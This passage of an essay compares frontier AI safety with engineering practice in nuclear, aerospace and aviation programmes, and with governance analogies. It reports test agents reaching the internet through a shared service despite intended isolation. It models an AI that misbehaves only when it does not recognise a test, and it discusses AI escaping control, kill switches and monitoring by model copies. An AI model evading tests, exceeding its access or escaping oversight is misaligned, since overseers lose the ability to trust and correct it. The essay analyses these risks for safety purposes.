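| Containment of failed tests | Mostly | Yes, except for crews | Yes, except for crews | Yes, except for crews | Usually | Yes, except for volunteers | Unreliable |
| One responsible organisation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, but one regulator | No, but one regulator | No |
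| State control of materials | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | Yes | Through licences | Partly | Partly, through chip exports |
| Recognised point for stopping | No | Before each flight | On paper | Before each return to sea | Licences and inspections | Before authorisation | Each company chooses |

Some entries are judgement calls. The Manhattan Project's test site could contain an ordinary failure, but the only safeguard against igniting the atmosphere was the physicists' calculation. The entry for nuclear power is "usually" because the operators at Chernobyl were running a safety test when their reactor exploded in 1986.

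None of the programmes met all eight conditions. Apollo came closest, and it still lost three astronauts in a ground test. The conditions make good engineering possible but do not guarantee it. The Shuttle had detailed specifications and a review before every launch, yet NASA kept flying it with known faults.

Frontier AI does not fully meet any of these conditions. Without an agreed end point, a government cannot tell whether a crash programme has succeeded. Without a specification, a theory of failure and realistic tests, engineers cannot use most of the methods that made rockets and reactors safer. The last three conditions are political. Congress could name a responsible regulator, control chips more tightly and require approval before a release without any scientific advance, but it cannot produce a theory of how models fail by passing a law.

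### Achiam and Byrnes on engineering practice

Joshua Achiam, later OpenAI's head of mission alignment, argued in 2021 that AI could be made safe with practices common in other engineering professions. He counted himself among the people worried about extinction, and thought that group was very foolish to reject those practices. In 2022 he called for a written specification, hundreds of pages long, that would define how a model should behave and how much error is acceptable in each area of use.

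Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in February 2026 with *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* He had worked as a physicist at an engineering firm where colleagues built missile guidance systems and an instrument for the Parker Solar Probe, which flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere. He worked on early-stage design and does not call himself an expert on his colleagues' methods.

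Byrnes's colleagues knew exactly what a device had to do and what conditions it had to survive. They used mathematical models to predict its performance from the properties of its parts, including what would happen if a part failed. Then they tested it, mainly to compare measurements with predictions. If a bracket survives a vibration test but bends twice as far as predicted, the engineers have missed something.

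With enough understanding, engineers can build a device that works the first time in a place where nobody could test it, as they did with the Parker instrument. AI developers rarely have this kind of understanding. For example, a company that measures how often its model lies usually has no theory that predicts the rate, so it cannot tell whether it should have expected a good result.

Byrnes thinks AGI would lack both a specification and a known environment. An engineer can require a sensor to report a measurement every few milliseconds, within set limits of noise and drift. But nobody could have written Jeff Bezos a specification for building Amazon in 1994, because the cloud computing business that Amazon later ran did not exist even as an idea. An AI that could build a business like Amazon would be valuable because it could do things nobody had thought to specify.

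He still hopes that engineers will eventually be able to apply these practices to AGI. AI systems will have to behave well the first time they have a chance to take power permanently, and nobody will get a second try. He considers careful engineering the bare minimum for that. The specification would probably have to cover a system's motives rather than its actions, and he admits he does not know how to write one. He also doubts that AI companies have the culture, the time or even the desire to do such work, so he thinks Achiam's criticism applies to OpenAI and its competitors.

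Byrnes rejects the idea that developers need to specify only what an AI must not do, such as break the law. He argues that a capable AI will find loopholes in any list it follows to the letter. If it follows the spirit of the list, he thinks a long one is unnecessary, since "Don't do bad things" would be enough.

The second part of his answer is hasty. Reasonable people disagree about when a model should give medical advice, and a written rule can settle the matter. One commenter on the essay noted that AI companies already write long specifications for such cases and expand them as models improve, so Achiam's proposal is close to current practice. But writing a rule down doesn't establish that a model will follow it in an unfamiliar situation, which is the problem Byrnes cares about.

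Another objection is that AI will improve gradually, which gives developers time to learn by trial and error. Byrnes compares this to checking whether a bomb will ignite the atmosphere by testing one with a tenth of the planned yield, then one with two tenths. The history of that problem supports him, because physicists learned much more about larger bombs by measuring how readily nitrogen fuses than they could have from a series of safe explosions.

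### The case for narrower uses

Several commenters thought engineers could achieve a lot without solving the whole problem. One suggested making a model resist certain attacks 99.99 per cent of the time, and noted that car engineers' work matters even though it does not solve every problem that cars cause for society.

Byrnes replies that this is like engineering a car for a warm, dry indoor track when people will drive it fast in cold rain. He distinguishes reliability (doing a specific thing in a specific situation) from robustness (continuing to work when the situation changes). He thinks current models can be very reliable but are not robust, because attackers can persuade any of them to break their rules.

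Even an agent that rarely makes mistakes is likely to make one if the task is long enough. If an agent gets each step right 99.99 per cent of the time and cannot correct its mistakes, it has about a 90 per cent chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error (0.9999^1,000) and about a 37 per cent chance of completing 10,000.

Other commenters proposed limiting what a system can affect. An AI that searches for mathematical proofs can be very useful without affecting anything else, because a separate program can check its proofs. Another suggestion was a switch, disconnected from every network, that cuts the power to a data centre. Engineers could make such a switch very reliable without predicting what the AI will do. But someone would have to realise in time that they needed it, and it would not stop a copy running elsewhere.

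One commenter proposed having many copies of a mostly trustworthy model monitor one another, the way engineers build reliable systems from unreliable parts. But the copies have the same weights, so an input that makes one fail will probably make the others fail too, and extra copies may add little protection.

Limited systems are a good use of existing engineering, and Byrnes accepts that working on them is better than nothing. His main worry about relying on them is that companies have a strong reason to build an AI that runs whole businesses unsupervised, because they could earn far more from it.

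### How engineers assure a critical system

Bloomfield and Rushby have long worked on software whose failure could kill people. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), they divide the engineering of a system such as an autopilot into eight steps to locate the difficulty more precisely.

1. Describe the environment, including the weather, the rest of the aircraft and the people involved.
2. State what the system should do, such as hold a set altitude.
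3. Look for hazards, the circumstances in which it could cause harm.
4. Write safety requirements, including acceptable failure rates.
5. Check that these requirements deal with every hazard.
6. Specify how the system will work.
7. Build it, and verify that it meets the specification and the safety requirements.
8. Write a safety case that justifies putting it into service.

Developers of general-purpose models struggle with steps 1 to 5 because they do not know how customers will use the model. They struggle with steps 6 and 7 because nobody understands in detail how a trained model works.

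Aviation has almost mastered step 7. Bloomfield and Rushby write that no modern aircraft has had an accident because of a failure at that step, and that the failures came from the requirements. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a single faulty sensor caused software to push the nose down. The safety requirements had not dealt properly with that fault. So even if an AI company could prove that its model followed a specification, it would still have to get the requirements right, which experienced aircraft makers still fail to do. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly criticise "guaranteed safe" AI, a proposal to verify AI systems mathematically, for explicitly covering only three of the eight steps.

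American regulators certify aeroplanes, engines and propellers, but not software separately, because its hazards depend on the aircraft and its use. Testing an AI model before release is more like certifying the software alone. A hospital and a bank might use the same model, but each would need its own hazard analysis, because one risks a wrong drug dose and the other a fraudulent payment.

Testers who do not understand how a model works can only try many inputs, attack it and see what happens. Bloomfield and Rushby say this gives "very low confidence" and that developers cannot reach the standard required of critical systems by doing ordinary testing more thoroughly.

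Aircraft engineers aim to keep the rate of the worst failures below one in a billion flight hours. To show that by testing alone, with 95 per cent confidence, they would need about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years with one aircraft, so they rely on their knowledge of the design instead. AI developers have an advantage in testing, because a million copies of a model could run for a total of 3 billion hours in about four months. But the result would apply only to that model doing similar work, and companies often replace a model or find new uses for it within months.

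Bloomfield and Rushby recommend depending less on the AI model. A reactor's protection system can shut the reactor down when a few measurements, such as temperature and pressure, leave a safe range, without needing a detailed picture of the core. They want similar "guards" around AI, simple enough for engineers to verify thoroughly.

Guards suit tasks where checking an action is easier than choosing it. A bank could let a model prepare payments while a short program rejects any that exceed a limit or go to an unapproved account. No short program can judge whether a new business plan is honest, so guards would be much less useful for the AI that Byrnes describes. OpenAI's monitoring in 2026 served as a guard, but it used a lot of computing, which suggests it was complex.

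They also consider arguments from design stronger than arguments from probability. An ordinary power reactor cannot explode like an atomic bomb because its fuel is unsuitable, and that is more convincing than a calculation that an explosion is unlikely. An AI developer could similarly argue that an agent cannot send money because it has no access to any account, but the argument fails if the developer is wrong about the access. In July 2026, OpenAI intended its test agents to have no internet connection, but they found one through a shared service.

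### Why a model differs from an O-ring

In October 2026 David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, left and called on AI companies to copy the nuclear industry's safeguards. He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). He wanted releases to have "layers of redundancy" and slow, careful planning, as quoted in Chen's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (2026). He also raised a problem that valves in a nuclear plant do not pose. Models are getting better at detecting tests, so they may behave differently in real use, he warned in Newtalk's *OpenAI前工程師：AI業應效法核電廠採多重安全防護* (2026).

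The Shuttle's O-rings also behaved differently in tests and in use, because most tests were done in warm conditions and Challenger launched in the cold. But the difference depended only on physical conditions, so an engineer who suspected the cold could chill a ring and measure how slowly it sprang back. A valve or an O-ring does not behave differently because someone is inspecting it. A model's behaviour, however, depends on the text and files it receives. These can contain signs of a test, such as an invented company name, so testing a model can change how it behaves.

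More tests may not help if a model can recognise them. Suppose a model does something seriously harmful in 1 of every 1,000 real tasks, but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 95 per cent of tests. If a company ran 10,000 tests, only 500 could reveal the behaviour, and there is about a 61 per cent chance that none would (0.999^500). If none did, the company would conclude by the usual statistical rule that the harmful rate was probably below 3 in 10,000, less than a third of the true rate. If the model could not recognise tests, the chance of 10,000 clean results would be about 1 in 22,000.

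This can happen even if the model has no hidden plan. It may have learned in training to be more cautious when a task looks like a test.

Simpler machines have also detected tests. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and ran the pollution controls fully only during them. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road. AI developers can also monitor models in real use, and a guard can block a forbidden payment whether or not the model detects a test. But monitoring in use finds a problem only after it has begun, which was soon enough to fix the cars but might be too late if an AI has already had one good chance to escape control.

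### A technology with many uses

AI, like electricity, is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy. Governments could keep atomic bombs from the public without depriving anyone of a useful product, but a similar ban on capable AI models would also block their use in medicine and science. Inspectors would have trouble separating civilian from military work, because the same data centre can do both. A regulator responsible for one industry would see only part of what a model does.

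Around 2019, Martin and Halina gave five reasons to distrust calls for a crash programme in AI in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*. The first was that physicists had done most of the hard science before 1942, while nobody understood the principles of intelligence. This makes the physics sound slightly too easy, since scientists discovered the xenon problem and the impurity in plutonium during the project. AI companies have also built very capable models without a theory of intelligence, so lacking one has slowed them less than the argument suggests, though the lack is still a serious problem for safety.

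Their second difference, that the bomb was a narrow, well-defined problem, has held up better. Everyone at Trinity knew at once that the bomb worked, whereas researchers still disagree about what would count as AGI. The third was the unusual concentration of talent. Many leading physicists had fled Central Europe for the United States, and the war brought them together on one project under military control. AI researchers mostly work for competing companies, and few would agree to move to a secret government laboratory.

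Martin and Halina's fourth difference was money. Private investors can now provide it on a scale that Martin and Halina thought only a wealthy state could raise, and probably only in wartime. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* reports that investors in Stargate, a private data-centre venture, promised between $100 billion and $500 billion, far more than the Manhattan Project cost even in today's money.

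The fifth difference is that fear of Nazi Germany gave the Manhattan Project a single urgent aim. AI companies also feel urgency, but they are competing with one another as well as with China, and each wants to win for itself.

In *Against historic normalization*, the historian Adam Tooze (2026) adds a financial contrast, repeating a colleague's point that cancelling the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. Stopping AI development might, which gives a government a strong reason not to try. Short pauses seem financially manageable, however. Anthropic disclosed one in September 2026 and still completed a record share offering in November. A long halt across the industry would be much harder to manage.

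Martin and Halina found one strong similarity between the Manhattan Project and AI development. The project succeeded in producing a working weapon, but its scientists failed to control how governments used the bomb or to prevent the arms race they had predicted. Technical skill may give AI researchers just as little influence over how governments use their systems.

They prefer to compare AI with the electrical grid. Private companies built the grid piece by piece while people argued about who should control it, and it needed regulation before it could work on a large scale. This comparison is a better guide to how AI spreads through an economy, but a poor guide to catastrophe, because electricity does not pursue aims and nobody can steal a power station by copying it, as they could an AI model.

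### Who decides

Rebecca Gibbons argues that analysts have neglected three parts of the nuclear comparison: command and control, safety, and the idea of a new Manhattan Project. She thinks a closer look at them shows that the US government needs time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, whereas people usually want speed from a Manhattan Project.

To support her warning about single decision-makers, Gibbons cites polls in which most Americans said they were uncomfortable with the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. Members of Congress have proposed limiting that authority for a first strike. Some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to take part in the decision.

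A missile launch kills people directly within about half an hour, while a released model does damage later, when other people misuse it. A company can sometimes withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall weights that the public has downloaded. For misalignment, the important decision may come before release, when the company starts training the model or gives it access to the company's internal systems.

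The possibility that one person could make a very serious mistake is reason enough to require a second approval, whether or not AI models technically resemble bombs. Congress could require this approval without waiting for other countries. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) argues that governing AI at home is more urgent than building international frameworks.

### Are analogies too easy to defend?

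In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Sophia Hatz reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She defends such comparisons while accepting that AI is a general-purpose technology, that private companies lead its development, and that inspectors would find software hard to monitor. She finds that researchers use the nuclear comparison in three ways that do not require the two technologies to be closely alike.

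One way to apply lessons from earlier programmes to AI is to borrow their concepts. During the Cold War, mutual assured destruction meant that neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. Some researchers have adapted this into "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which states avoid seeking dominance because rivals could sabotage their AI systems.

In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve the American lead. An AI treaty that froze one country's advantage could fail for the same reason.

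Finally, history can widen the range of options people take seriously. Governments once discussed giving up national control of atomic energy, so proposing international control of AI is not absurd.

Hatz's defence could justify almost any comparison, including one between AI and medieval guilds, which would probably also produce some concepts, warnings and bold ideas. If a nuclear policy would work for AI, researchers have found a model to copy, and if it would not, Hatz counts that discovery as an important lesson, so no result could show that the comparison was a waste of time.

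Hatz's selection of works also favours her conclusion. She excluded works that made no recommendations for AI governance, so the 43 were unlikely to include any by researchers who had decided there were no lessons in nuclear history.

Her argument holds if history only suggests ideas and other evidence has to support them. A borrowed concept is useful if it points to a condition that people can check. Nuclear deterrence worked, as far as it did, because each side knew that the other could strike back. Deterrence by sabotage would require states to know how advanced a rival's AI project was, and to be able to do damage the rival could not quickly repair. Intelligence agencies could investigate whether both conditions hold.

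The comparison between chips and uranium also needs its own evidence. Some researchers want governments to control advanced chips because, like uranium, they are physical things that developers need. But chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and someone who steals a model's weights can use the model without training it. The best argument for controlling chips is that only a few companies can make them, which is true regardless of what happened with uranium.

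A warning from an earlier programme applies to AI only if the cause of the earlier failure is also present in AI. Bhardwaj's use of nuclear history shows how easily such comparisons can go wrong. *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* calls AI companies hostages of one another and suggests the nuclear industry's self-regulation as a blueprint. American utilities all feared an accident, which gave each of them a reason to keep the others careful. But Bhardwaj also uses "hostages" to mean that one company's recklessness may force its rivals to follow. The utilities' inspection system was not designed to deal with this pressure to take more risk.

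Widening the options people consider is the weakest of Hatz's three benefits, because history makes bad ideas respectable as well as good ones. The Baruch Plan makes international control easier to propose, but the Manhattan Project also makes a secret national race easier to propose. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) warns that military use of AI is lowering safety thresholds, which would harm American security. It argues that AI in defence systems should meet the risk thresholds already established for other critical systems. People who invoke the nuclear arms race to justify speed often leave out the strict safety requirements that governments came to impose on reactors.
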